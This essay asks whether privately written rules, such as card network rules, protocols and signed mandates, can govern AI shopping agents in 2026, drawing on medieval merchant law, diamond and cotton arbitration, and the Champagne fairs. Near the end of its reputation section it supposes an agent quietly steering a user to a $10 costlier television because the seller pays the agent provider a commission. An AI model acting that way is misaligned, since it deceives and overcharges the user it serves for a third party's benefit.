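# Card networks, internet standards and merchant law as models for privately written rules for AI agents

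## Private rules and the AI agents they are meant to govern

Private ordering means governing conduct through rules that private parties, rather than a legislature, write and apply. Stock exchanges, homeowners' associations and credit card networks all govern this way. By late 2026, companies and standards bodies were writing such rules for AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that take actions, such as purchases, with little or no human approval of each step. Most of this work came before any legislation, so a good deal depends on whether private rules can be effective.

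Three older bodies of private rules offer evidence. Merchant law, or *lex mercatoria*, refers to the customs that are traditionally said to have governed medieval traders, and also to the modern idea of a commercial law independent of states. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard connect banks and set the rules for card payments. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body, writes many of the internet's core standards, which nobody is obliged to adopt.

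Snyder, in *Private Lawmaking* (2003), argues that the term "private ordering" is too mild when a small group makes rules for millions of outsiders. He thinks such rules should be called law, by which he means rules that can be used to predict how a court will act. He also distinguishes private rule-makers with a direct stake in the contracts they affect, such as a bankers' committee writing rules for the banks' own business, from those without one, such as the American Law Institute, which drafts model rules of contract and property. The agent rules of 2026 come mostly from companies with a stake. Visa and Mastercard want agents to pay by card, and Meta hopes that fees on its agent's checkouts will cover the cost of running it.

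The word "agent" causes some confusion because it has an older legal meaning, a person whom someone else, the principal, authorises to deal with third parties on the principal's behalf. An AI shopping agent likewise deals with a shop on a user's behalf, but software cannot be sued or made to pay, so the company behind it matters more than the word suggests. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying the law of human agents directly to software. They treat that law as a specification of harms that engineers can design against. Their useful list of old problems in trade at a distance covers what counts as a binding contract, how the seller can be sure of payment, and what happens after a mistaken purchase.

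### What makes a private rule bind

A rule has binding force when people follow it even at moments when they would rather not. Four things can supply that force.

The most obvious is agreement by contract. Snyder gives the example of the letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who hands over specified documents, such as proof of shipment. A firm in Gary, Indiana might sell corn to a buyer in China it has never met, with three banks between them and the laws of several jurisdictions involved. Little drafting was needed when Snyder wrote, because the letter would incorporate a pamphlet of forty-nine articles from the International Chamber of Commerce. Experts he consulted put the share of international letters that did so in the high nineties per cent. No legislature had voted on the pamphlet. The buyer and the seller had very likely never read it, so their consent consisted of a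 signature on a bank's form.

Fear of being excluded from trade, membership or access can make people follow rules they never signed. A trader who will need the others next year may keep a rule for that reason alone. Online shops already exclude software, because their security systems block automated visitors. But whoever excludes others can lose business too. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's guide to the Black Friday and Cyber Monday weekend, warned merchants that blocking all bots would turn away agents acting for paying customers.

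Other rules bind because anyone who ignores them cannot connect. A program that sends email in its own format breaks no law and incurs no fine, but nobody receives the mail. People follow a protocol, a shared specification that lets independently built systems communicate, because their systems need to work with everyone else's. In 2026, for example, some shopping agents could complete a purchase only at stores that supported their protocol.

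Public backing, meaning the support of courts, statutes, treaties or regulators, can extend a private rule to people who never agreed to it. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have enacted, gives "clearinghouse rules and the like" the effect of agreements even if not everyone concerned has agreed to them. Clearinghouses are associations through which banks settle cheques with one another. In 2003 the one in New York belonged to eleven large banks, and Snyder points out that its rules affected when ordinary customers got their money.

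These forces are hard to separate in practice. A contract depends on the courts as soon as one side refuses to perform, and Snyder concedes that most privately made law ultimately depends on the power of the state. A card network has contracts with its banks, can expel them, and runs a system they need. When such a regime works, it isn't obvious which of these is responsible, and most of the disagreement about private rules is over that question.

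### One purchase, step by step

Take a user who wants a television for video games and will pay up to $600.

By instructing an agent, the user also deals, knowingly or not, with the agent provider, the company that offers and runs the agent. The instruction may include limits. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) describes a payment option that Mastercard released on 17 September 2026. The cardholder gives the agent a virtual card and can cap its spending, restrict it to certain retailers or require their own approval for each checkout. A mandate is a signed digital record of what the user authorised. Mastercard calls its version Verifiable Intent.

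Next the agent searches, reading the product data and prices that merchants publish. A lot can go wrong before any money moves. In autumn 2026 Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, fifteen trips each. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work with games.

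Once the agent has chosen a merchant, the merchant has to decide whether to let it in. Forter distinguishes agents that check out through a commerce protocol, where the store provides a checkout built for software, from agents that use the store's ordinary pages as a person would, adding items to the cart, filling in the forms and paying. The second kind looks much like the automated traffic that shops try to stop, so merchants want a way to recognise honest agents. Visa offers a Trusted Agent Protocol and a directory of verified agents for this purpose, and Visa (2026) says that Cloudflare and Akamai, which supply infrastructure to many websites, are helping merchants install the system. Walmart has built its own system for admitting agents, the Walmart Agent Gateway, through which Meta's agent Muse could look for deals by late November, as the trade news site PYMNTS reported in *Walmart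 Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

Payment brings in the most parties. Instead of the card number, the agent can hold a token, a substitute number that works only for one agent, merchant or purpose. A digital wallet may sit between the agent and the card. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, counted about 200 agents paying through Link, the wallet of the payments company Stripe, in October 2026. The merchant sends the payment request to its bank, the acquirer. The card network carries the request to the cardholder's bank, the issuer, which approves or declines it. In Visa's European programme, the issuer also checked the cardholder's identity with a passkey, a cryptographic credential that replaces a password, partly to comply with European law on customer authentication.

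Delivery adds a carrier to the transaction and is often when the user learns what the agent bought. If the television is wrong, the user can ask the merchant for a refund or the issuer for a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment through the network's dispute procedure. Mastercard told Sataua that agent purchases would carry the same protections as other card purchases, but did not specify who would be responsible for a purchase outside the user's instructions.

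Contracts cover this chain unevenly. The user has one with the agent provider and one with the issuer. The merchant has one with the acquirer, and both banks have agreements with the network. But an agent provider and a merchant whose site the agent uses may have no agreement beyond the terms posted on that site. Something other than a contract would probably have to make a private rule binding on those two.

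### Who was writing the rules in late 2026

Card networks had moved early. Besides the systems already described, Visa and Mastercard were working with the payments company Ant International on a "know your agent" framework. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) describes the project. The name echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks run on account holders. An executive at ACI Worldwide, a payments company, told Sataua that the networks were in a "land grab for infrastructure standards" and that whoever sets the standards could keep the commerce in its own environment for decades.

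AI companies had their own protocols, including OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. They also had a reason to cooperate, since an agent is less useful to its user if it cannot communicate with other companies' agents. In November, PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival companies were developing shared protocols for this reason.

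Two standards bodies were working on ways to prove what the user wanted. EMVCo, the technical body that manages the card industry's EMV specifications, had published a draft framework for agent payments by card and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework is meant to let the parties to a card payment see what the consumer authorised the agent to do, information that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards, wanted open standards for proving human authorisation cryptographically. Its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argued for them in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), where he said the question of who or what is really behind an agent's transaction was unresolved.

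Online shops and the firms that serve them were also writing rules. Walmart, Shopify and Stripe joined Meta, the AI company Sierra and others to draft an open standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Several of these companies are involved in more than one effort. Walmart is helping to write a common standard and also runs a private gateway, while Visa promotes its own protocol and is developing a joint framework with its main competitor. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) told merchants that there would probably be no single winning protocol.

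### How far live use had got

Agents made real purchases throughout 2026. Visa (2026) reported live transactions in the United States in April, and by July more than 30 European issuers had completed agent purchases at independent merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com. Use by the general public came later. Muse, which Meta introduced in September, placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw across its merchant network in the last full week of November, ahead of Grok (19%) and ChatGPT (18%).

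Agents still handled only a tiny share of online spending. Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). It had processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days of 2025, which suggests that agents accounted for roughly one dollar in two thousand. Stripe is only one processor, so the total for agent orders must be higher, but American consumers spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday alone (Adobe, *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online*, 2026).

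Growth figures look very different. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders during the holiday week as in the 2025 peak season, mostly because there had been so few in 2025. Adobe found that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% in a year, but this measures visits, and a person may well complete the purchase after an AI assistant starts the visit. Wahba reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. Muse, the busiest shopping agent of the season, still showed the user each purchase for final approval as of September, which makes it a borderline case under the definition.

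The route the orders took may matter more for private rules, because a protocol's rules bind only agents that cannot buy without the protocol. In the week of 7 September, 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' ordinary pages and the rest went through a protocol. By the week of 23 November, the share going through ordinary pages had risen to 80%, so most orders came from software that could buy without a protocol. Muse and Grok both shop through ordinary pages. These figures come from one company and cover less than three months, and the shift could reverse as quickly as it happened.

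### Three questions and four views

Merchant law, card rulebooks and internet standards differ in age, membership and subject, but we can ask of each why people obey, what happens to those who don't, and who decides disputes. A regime can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Email standards, for example, are very widely followed, but they give a user no judge to complain to when a message goes missing.

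Four views of what makes private rules work give competing answers.

- Reputation suffices: traders who expect to meet again, and who hear how others have behaved, keep the rules because a bad name would cost them future business.
- Private rules need the state: reputation and expulsion reach only so far, and behind every durable private regime stand courts or statutes that make its decisions stick.
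- Control of a needed network suffices: whoever runs a system that others cannot do without can set the terms of entry, fine those who break them and cut off the rest.
- Voluntary standards suffice: where everyone gains from compatible systems, people adopt a good specification without being forced to.

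## The view that reputation and exclusion are enough

The best-known argument that reputation suffices, without courts or police, is a piece of game theory about medieval merchants. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, started from a puzzle about the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from much of Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant could show a sample, take an order for more, and deliver something worse after the fair had closed. By then no judge at the fair could seize his goods, and yet merchants went on accepting one another's promises. (Historians who have worked in the archives dispute how private the justice of the fairs really was.)

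### One trade between strangers

Milgrom and colleagues treat a single trade as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both were honest. Two honest traders each earn a profit of 1, which is the unit for every other quantity in the model. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, while the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything, just as if they hadn't traded.

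| A trader's payoff | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trader is honest | 1 | −β |
| Trader cheats | α | 0 |

Suppose α is 1.5. A seller who ships poor cloth to an honest buyer then earns 1.5 instead of 1. If the two will trade only one time, the seller ships poor cloth. The buyer expects this and cheats too, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 1.

Repeated trade reduces the incentive to cheat. The size of this effect depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a unit of profit from the next trade. δ is close to 1 when trades come often and close to 0 when the next trade is years away or may never happen. Two people who trade every month have a high δ, so each can keep the other honest by threatening to cheat next time.

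Honest trade can hold even if the same two traders never meet again. Suppose that traders change partners every round but everyone knows how everyone else behaved in the last round. The next honest merchant a cheat meets can then punish him, even though the cheat never harmed that merchant. In this game the merchant punishes the cheat by cheating him, which is profitable in itself, and a merchant who fails to punish when he should becomes the next target. If δ is high enough, honest trade holds across the whole community.

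Reputation and exclusion don't deter cheating when traders know nothing about one another. Milgrom and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model borrowed from the economist Robert Townsend, in which two endless lines of traders move past each other in opposite directions. No pair ever meets twice, and nothing a trader does can affect how later partners treat him. Everyone therefore cheats in every deal, however much they care about the future.

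These strangers lack information about each other, and it is hard to supply. Checking up on a partner takes time or money, and much of the benefit goes to other people, since a cheat who expects traders to check will behave better towards all of them. A victim also has little reason to report what happened, because his money is already gone and a complaint would only cost him more.

### A judge who cannot make anyone pay

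Milgrom and colleagues propose a private judge, whom they call the law merchant. The judge hears complaints and keeps a list of unpaid judgments but cannot collect on them. Each trade has five steps.

1. Query: each trader may ask the judge, at a cost of Q, whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. Trade: the two deal, honestly or not.
3. Appeal: a trader whose partner cheated may complain, at a cost of C, but only if he made a query beforehand.
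4. Award: the judge, who in the basic model is honest and never mistaken, awards the victim a sum J.
5. Payment: the cheat pays or refuses. Paying J costs him f(J), which may be more than J if, for example, he has to sell land in a hurry. If he refuses, the judgment stays on the list for good.

Traders with clean records are supposed to query every time and to deal honestly with anyone else who has queried and has a clean record. They refuse honest trade to everyone else. Victims are supposed to appeal, and cheats to pay. Every one of these actions costs something, so would self-interested people really perform them? Theorem 3 of the paper gives the condition under which they would:

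(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

The formula combines three people's decisions. The left-hand side comes from the decision of a cheat who has just lost his case. If he refuses to pay, he saves f(J) but loses all future honest trade, which would have earned him 1 − Q each time, the profit from a deal minus the cost of the query. That income, discounted and summed from the next trade onwards, is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) today. He pays as long as f(J) is no greater than this.

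The term α − 1 on the right-hand side is the extra profit from cheating. A trader who knows he will have to pay f(J) afterwards stays honest if f(J) is at least α − 1. The last term, f(C), is there because the victim appeals only if the award J covers the cost C of complaining. Since f rises with the size of the payment, J ≥ C is equivalent to f(J) ≥ f(C). The condition uses the maximum of the two terms because the award has to both deter cheating and make complaining worthwhile.

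Suppose that α = 1.5, Q = 0.1 and C = 0.3, and that nothing is lost in making a payment, so f(J) = J. The award must be at least 0.5 to cancel the gain from cheating, which is also enough to cover the victim's 0.3. At δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 0.9 × 0.9/0.1, or 8.1, so any award from 0.5 to 8.1 works. The judge could fine a cheat sixteen times what he gained and still expect him to pay. At δ = 0.3, future trade is worth only about 0.39, so a cheat would leave the market rather than pay 0.5, and no award works. For any award to work, 0.9δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 0.5, which requires a δ of about 0.36 or more.

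Frequent trade can make up for very bad conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings seven times the profit of an honest deal, a query costs a third of that profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the recipient. Traders still have just enough reason to stay honest if δ, the value they place on next period's profit relative to this period's, is 0.9.

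A trader can appeal to the judge only if he first made a query about his partner. This gives him a selfish reason to check, and by checking he helps enforce judgments won by people he has never met. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that traders need only adequate information, in this case whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, and that a complete public history of everyone's transactions, such as a blockchain provides, would be more than they need. Almendares also points out that a cheat can clear his record by paying the judgment.

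Milgrom and colleagues analyze one kind of extortion by a dishonest judge, who threatens to report a nonexistent judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. Honest trade can survive if traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand again and again. The trader then refuses and sits out that round, and the judge loses a fee and gains nothing. But this takes more patience. With the numbers above, δ has to be at least about 0.61 before a trader will refuse even a trivial bribe. They thought that stopping a judge from taking money to conceal a real judgment would be harder, and they left that problem unsolved.

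They also acknowledged that the model covers a single trading centre and does not explain how news of a default in one town reached the next. The judge's list is useful only if traders keep the same names, since a trader who returned under a new name would no longer be linked to the judgments against him.

### Merchants who judged their own disputes

*Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), by the economic historian Avner Greif, concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. Some of their letters survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. A merchant in Egypt could send goods to an agent in Sicily, but the agent might report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference. On Greif's account, the merchants hired agents from within the group, reported misconduct in their letters, and refused to employ anyone who had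 cheated a member. An agent who stole from one merchant therefore risked losing his income from all of them. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie later argued from the same body of letters that the traders also made considerable use of courts, so the case is weaker support than it once appeared for the view that reputation and exclusion are enough.

Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, examined such a system whose members could still be interviewed, the Diamond Dealers Club in New York. The club had 2,000 members, who handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States. Dealers often sold on thirty or sixty days' credit, and a handshake with the words *mazel u'broche* (luck and blessing) made the deal binding. They had good reason to avoid the courts, because a judgment in New York could take up to three years, and a mid-sized dealer whose capital was tied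 up for that long might have to stop trading.

Anyone who joins the club agrees to bring disputes with other members to its arbitrators. Members filed about 150 complaints a year. Thirty to forty went to judgment, and most of the rest ended in compulsory conciliation. The arbitrators rule within ten days of a hearing and can impose penalties well beyond the loss. In one case, a dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it. The arbitrators ordered him to apologise in public and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

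The club officially keeps a case secret if the loser pays promptly. If he has not paid within ten working days, it hangs his picture in the clubroom with the decision and notifies the other exchanges in the world federation, which had twenty members. The judge in the model keeps a very similar list, which includes only disputes where someone has refused to pay. Bernstein gives a practical reason for the secrecy. If the club published only the size of each award, a dealer who had honestly misunderstood a large deal would look worse than one who had stolen a small stone. Publishing the facts as well would require written findings and rules of evidence, and would cause delay.

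The arbitrators suspend members more readily than they expel them, because an expelled dealer may feel that he has nothing left to lose and sue the club. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for disparaging the trade to the press. Bernstein says the real reason was that he published a list of diamond prices. Rapaport had not broken a contract or failed to pay a debt, and the club could not drive him out of the business. He challenged the expulsion in court, settled, rejoined and eventually became an arbitrator there. Bernstein concludes that exclusion works only when it gives traders information they value. This limit gives members some protection against a club that abuses its power, although Rapaport's lawsuit also helped him. After the case, the club expelled members only once a court had confirmed the arbitrators' decision.

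American cotton merchants had a similar system, which Bernstein (2001) reconstructed in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* from arbitration files, interviews and surveys. One of its two main tribunals belonged to the Memphis Cotton Exchange, whose ninety member firms typically handled about three-quarters of the American trade. That tribunal decided cases in 39 days on average. The other tribunal heard disputes between merchants and textile mills and sent its opinions to everyone in both trade associations, with the parties' names removed, though members often learned the names through gossip.

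A merchant who defies an award can lose his membership, and the associations send out circulars naming him. Three of the four regional associations also treat defiance of another association's award as grounds for expulsion, so a merchant cannot simply move his business to the next region. Of thirteen mills that Bernstein asked, twelve were willing to buy from a merchant who belonged to no association. When asked about a merchant whom an association had expelled, six said no and three said it was unlikely. One mill said expulsion was usually "a death blow". The sample is small and records only what mills said they would do, but it suggests that being expelled hurts a merchant's business more than never having joined.

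The mills faced no expulsion, because a mill can make money without belonging to its association. But there are few mills, so merchants and bankers soon hear when one has ignored an award. The mill may then have to pay cash in advance or a higher price, or find that nobody will sell to it.

These findings fit the argument that judges and reputation work best together. Cotton arbitrators award the difference between the contract price and the market price, plus half a cent a pound, and nothing for lost profits. A mill that has to stop its machines because the cotton never arrived bears that loss itself. Bernstein argues that merchants would break their contracts too often if money were the only penalty, and that the fear of a bad name provides the extra deterrence. But she doubts that reputation would be enough alone, because cotton prices swing so widely that gossip would be unlikely to hold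 a merchant to a contract that had become ruinous.

In the version of the game theory model where everyone knows how everyone else behaved, the community also punishes traders who keep dealing honestly with a cheat. American antitrust law forbids the cotton associations to do the same, so each firm decides for itself whether to shun an expelled merchant. Bernstein sees an advantage in this, because merchants who think the arbitrators got a case wrong can ignore the expulsion. Bernstein also found that after an ordinary breach, traders might only refuse to deal for a while or spread a little gossip before cooperating again.

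Each of the two main cotton tribunals decided only about two cases a year. Bernstein takes this as a sign that cheating was rare, and her interviews support that view. One merchant with nearly sixty years in the business could think of only two or three people he would no longer deal with. But a count of complaints leaves out cheating that victims didn't notice.

### The grocer who kept his customers

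In May 1622 the Court of Star Chamber in London found a grocer named Francis Newton guilty of cheating for nearly a decade on the weight of goods and their containers. It fined him £1,000, roughly £169,000 in today's money, and ordered him to apologise in front of his guild, the Grocers' Company. Kadens, in *Cheating Pays*, uses the case to argue against the theory that reputation keeps merchants honest. It is a strong test because Newton dealt repeatedly with the same people, who knew one another and gossiped freely, and he answered to a powerful guild and had courts nearby. More than a hundred people had given evidence in three lawsuits, and talk of his dishonesty had spread from London into the countryside.

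He stayed in business at the same address until he died in 1630. Merchants kept selling him expensive goods, and his old customers came back. Fathers still sent him their sons as apprentices. The nephew who had testified for him and inherited the shop became a governor of the Grocers' Company, a knight and a very rich man.

Kadens explains this by distinguishing big cheats from small ones. Everyone notices a shipment that never arrives or a bill that goes unpaid, but the buyer of a slightly underweight sack may never find out. If he does, the seller can plausibly call it a mistake, and the buyer cannot be sure that it wasn't. Even a buyer who feels certain may say nothing, because complaining is a nuisance, because he wants to keep buying from the shop, or because he doubts that anyone will believe him. A bad reputation then forms too slowly to matter, or not at all, and a merchant who takes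 a little from many people profits.

Milgrom and colleagues left this possibility out, since in their model every victim knows that his partner cheated and the judge is always right, but it is easy to add. With the earlier numbers, if a grocer gains 0.05 on each sale by giving short weight and the customer loses the same amount, an award of 0.05 would compensate the customer. But complaining costs 0.3, so he lets it go. The judge could award more. If one short sale in fifty is discovered, the award must be at least fifty times the gain, or 2.5, to make cheating unprofitable. At δ = 0.9 the grocer would pay up to 8.1 to stay in business, so he would pay this award. If only one short sale in five hundred is discovered, the award would have to be 25. He would refuse to pay that, and even the risk of losing all his future trade would be too small to keep him honest.

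Newton also stayed in business after 1622, when everyone knew he had cheated. The model may explain this, since a cheat who accepts his punishment is supposed to return to good standing, and Newton had apologised publicly. But that doesn't explain why he was able to keep trading in the years before the trial, when rumours were already going round.

Reputations can also be faked. In *The Dark Side of Reputation* (Oxford Law Blogs), Kadens describes Thomas Moxon, a young London merchant of the same period who bought cloth on credit, secretly handed it to a partner for export, and fled overseas when the debts became pressing. His suppliers had asked one acquaintance about him. They believed he was a citizen of London, a member of the Merchant Adventurers (a trading company with a monopoly) and a landowner in Yorkshire, but they had checked none of this, and all of it was false. A list of unpaid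 judgments might not have helped them, since a man who plans a single large fraud places no value on future trade (δ is zero) and can keep a clean record until he leaves. News of cheating also did not always spread as freely as the theory assumes, because merchants who knew that someone was a cheat sometimes kept it to themselves so that their competitors would go on trading with him.

### Weighing the goods

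Bernstein's cotton study seems to directly contradict Kadens. Bernstein argues that reputation is especially useful for breaches of minor terms about quality and delivery, which nobody would take to arbitration. Gossip takes almost no money or effort, so the threat of it is believable even when the threat of a formal claim is not.

I think both can be right, because they are describing different small breaches.

 

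A cotton buyer who receives a slightly poorer grade than he ordered can see the difference when he inspects the bales, even if proving it to an arbitrator would cost more than the claim is worth. Reputation can deal with that kind of breach because the buyer can tell other traders about it. Newton's customers often could not see the breach, so they could not warn others.

The best reply to Kadens is therefore that merchant groups can change what the parties can see, without relying on gossip. When dealers close a sale on the floor of the Diamond Dealers Club, a club employee weighs the stone and issues an official slip, which the arbitrators accept as conclusive evidence of the weight, so Newton's method would have failed there. A broker might also tell a seller that a buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and pocket the difference. To prevent this, the club has a procedure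 in which the buyer seals the stone in an envelope, writes the terms of his offer on the outside and signs across the seal, so the seller can read the true price. Bernstein says that reputation could not easily police this dishonesty because it is so hard to detect. The cotton trade set up a separate board to settle disputes about the quality of a bale, on which two honest people might well disagree.

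So a group can use private rules to police minor cheating if it pays for measurement and everyone trusts whoever does the measuring. The measurer can be a government body. From 1972, the cotton board arranged for a section of the US Department of Agriculture to judge quality on its behalf.

The reply works less well for people who have no say in the rules. Diamond dealers and cotton merchants run their own associations and can insist on a scale. Large firms can write inspection rights and fixed penalties into their contracts, as Kadens notes, but consumers mostly accept the seller's terms and cannot monitor what they get. One remedy she considers is the *qui tam* action, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds, and that requires a public court.

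The user who asked an agent for a television under $600 is in much the same position as Newton's customers. Suppose the agent regularly picks a set that costs $10 more than an equally good one because the seller pays the agent provider a commission. The television works and the price is within the limit, so the user has no reason to complain and other users hear nothing. A signed mandate would prove that the agent stayed under $600, but the user would discover the extra $10 only if someone also kept a record of the sets the agent found and passed over, and the user had a reason to look at it.

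## The view that private rules need the state

The private judge in the game theory model was based at the Champagne fairs, and historians have since searched the records for such a judge. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) found many judges at the fairs, but all of them drew their authority from a count, a town or the church.

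For much of the thirteenth century these fairs were the centre of European trade. Six fairs a year, each lasting about six weeks, rotated among four towns. Flemish and French traders brought cloth and wool, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. Milgrom, North and Weingast assumed that nobody at the fairs could force a cheat to pay. If somebody could, merchants had much less reason to spend money checking one another's records or to organise boycotts.

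### The judges at Champagne

The counts of Champagne ran courts at four levels, from the village mayor up to a high tribunal in Troyes. By the 1170s they had added fair-wardens, officials who dealt only with the fairs. By the 1220s at the latest, the wardens held court throughout each fair, and merchants could register contracts with them or complain about unpaid debts. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods and fine or imprison people. Edwards and Ogilvie say these wardens were the men the 1990 paper took for private judges. Merchants could also appeal the wardens' rulings to higher courts. A Genoese who lost a claim against another Italian in 1306 took it to the Parlement de Paris, the French king's court of appeal.

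Foreign merchants had some choice of judge. A charter of 1252 let them take a case at Provins to the mayor instead of the count's officials. Court fees were the towns' only regular income, so the town courts had good reason to please merchants. For the first week of the autumn fair at Provins, a priory judged everyone. Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged impartial judgments, which is also why defenders of private courts often praise competition. But the competing courts here were all public bodies.

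The counts also did things that a merchants' association would have found difficult. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, the count wrote to the regent of France to demand compensation. Later counts guaranteed loans to borrowers whom a merchant could hardly sue. In 1221 the countess of Flanders borrowed a large sum at the fairs, on condition that the count of Champagne would ban her merchants if she failed to repay. A few years later, a group of Sienese refused to lend an abbey 3,000 livres until the count guaranteed the loan.

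After 1260 the wardens also used exclusion, the penalty on which the private model depends. If a debtor had left Champagne, they wrote to the authorities wherever he was and asked them to seize his goods or send him back. If at least three letters brought no result, the wardens could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299 or 1300 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant of Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's side and decided that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban London's merchants rather than Florence's, because London's court had refused to act.

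The procedure was slow. Florence once put the wardens off for four years, and at one point told them it was too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. There is also no evidence that the wardens used bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, by which time the fairs had flourished for eighty years.

Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants paid their debts in those eighty years because a debtor could escape the courts of Champagne only by staying away for good, and most merchants stood to lose more in future trade than they owed. This explanation has a good deal in common with the model they reject, since both depend on the value of future trade. But in their account, other traders don't have to recognise a debtor who comes back or refuse his business, because one creditor and a bailiff are enough to make him pay.

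### What happened when the crown took over

Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285. The taxes collected at five of the fairs rose from about 5,800 livres around 1275 to 8,383 in 1296, then fell by 60% to 3,320 in 1298–99 and to 1,760 by about 1310. The crown introduced new taxes between 1292 and 1296, which may have inflated the 1296 figure, but the 1298–99 total was also well below that of around 1275.

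Edwards and Ogilvie blame royal policy. In 1297 Flanders had allied itself with England against France. On 2 January, at the opening of the year's first fair, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants, confiscated their goods and sold them for the king's benefit. Without their goods, some of the Flemings could not make payments they had promised at the fairs, and the authorities banned them from the fairs for not paying. Ypres alone lost an estimated 26,000 livres that year. In 1294 Flemish cloth had made up 40% of the value of the cloth one Sienese firm bought at the fairs, which gives an idea of the trade they lost. The crown had also arrested Italian merchants in 1291 and released them for large payments, and in 1303 it banned the export of wool and cloth.

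Other historians have pointed to the growth of cloth-making in Italy and the new sea route to Flanders as causes of the fall. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the Italian industry changed too late to be a cause, and that sea transport cost more than road transport.

They infer that public policy determined whether the fairs prospered or declined. The counts had offered security and courts to everyone, while the kings turned the same services into privileges that they could sell or withdraw. We cannot tell from the tax figures how much of the earlier success was due to the courts, since the counts also protected the roads, built canals and refused to favour local merchants over foreigners. As the events of 1297 showed, a ruler who could enforce everyone's contracts could also rob a whole community of traders, so state power does not always make private dealings safer.

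### An abbot's court at St Ives

The best English evidence comes from St Ives in Huntingdonshire, a village that had one of the largest fairs in the country. Henry I gave Ramsey Abbey the fair and the right to hold a court in 1110 (*Grant of a Fair to Ramsey Abbey, 1110*, Medieval Sourcebook). *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs 2002) examines the court's records from 1270 to 1324 to find out who was in charge.

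The abbot's officers ran the court, seized the goods of defendants who failed to appear and took some of the losers to jail, and the fines went to the abbey. Traders seem to have taken this for granted. In 1293, after a local woman's servant tried to seize a merchant's goods, the merchant argued that only the abbot and his bailiffs had that power. Merchants did help to give judgment, but unfree tenants did the same in ordinary manor courts.

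The court had rules that people knew how to use. In the same year, a man named William Martin was sued over an £11 debt to a London cloth merchant. Two days into the case he produced a written receipt, almost certainly forged, since the creditor lived sixty miles away. The plaintiff asked for a jury. Martin replied that nobody could challenge another person's deed, and the court agreed and fined the plaintiff for making a false claim. Sachs reasons that Martin would not have taken this risk without being confident of the rule. But Sachs found no sign that anyone at St Ives thought of such rules as part of a commercial law that applied beyond the village.

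*Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, a later essay on the same records, gives more weight to reputation. It argues that the court attracted cases by combining reputational penalties with the force needed to govern a mixed crowd of traders, and by relying on what the community already knew. This resembles Bernstein's account of the cotton trade, in which judges and reputation work best together, except that the abbot's court could also jail people.

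### Why custom stayed local

St Ives is only one court, and an unusually well-documented one. *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (Kadens 2012) gives a more general reason to doubt that merchants had a single law. A custom is what people in a particular place usually do and expect of one another, and it rarely stays the same when it moves to a town with different habits. Kadens describes custom in its natural state as "fluid, uncertain, equitable, and communitarian" (quoted in Legal History Blog 2016). The parts of commercial law that did spread widely came mostly from contracts and statutes.

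Merchants could manage without a shared law because brokers helped outsiders trade under local customs. Kadens had argued earlier, in *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), that merchant custom also relied on public police power and might have failed to regulate trade without it.

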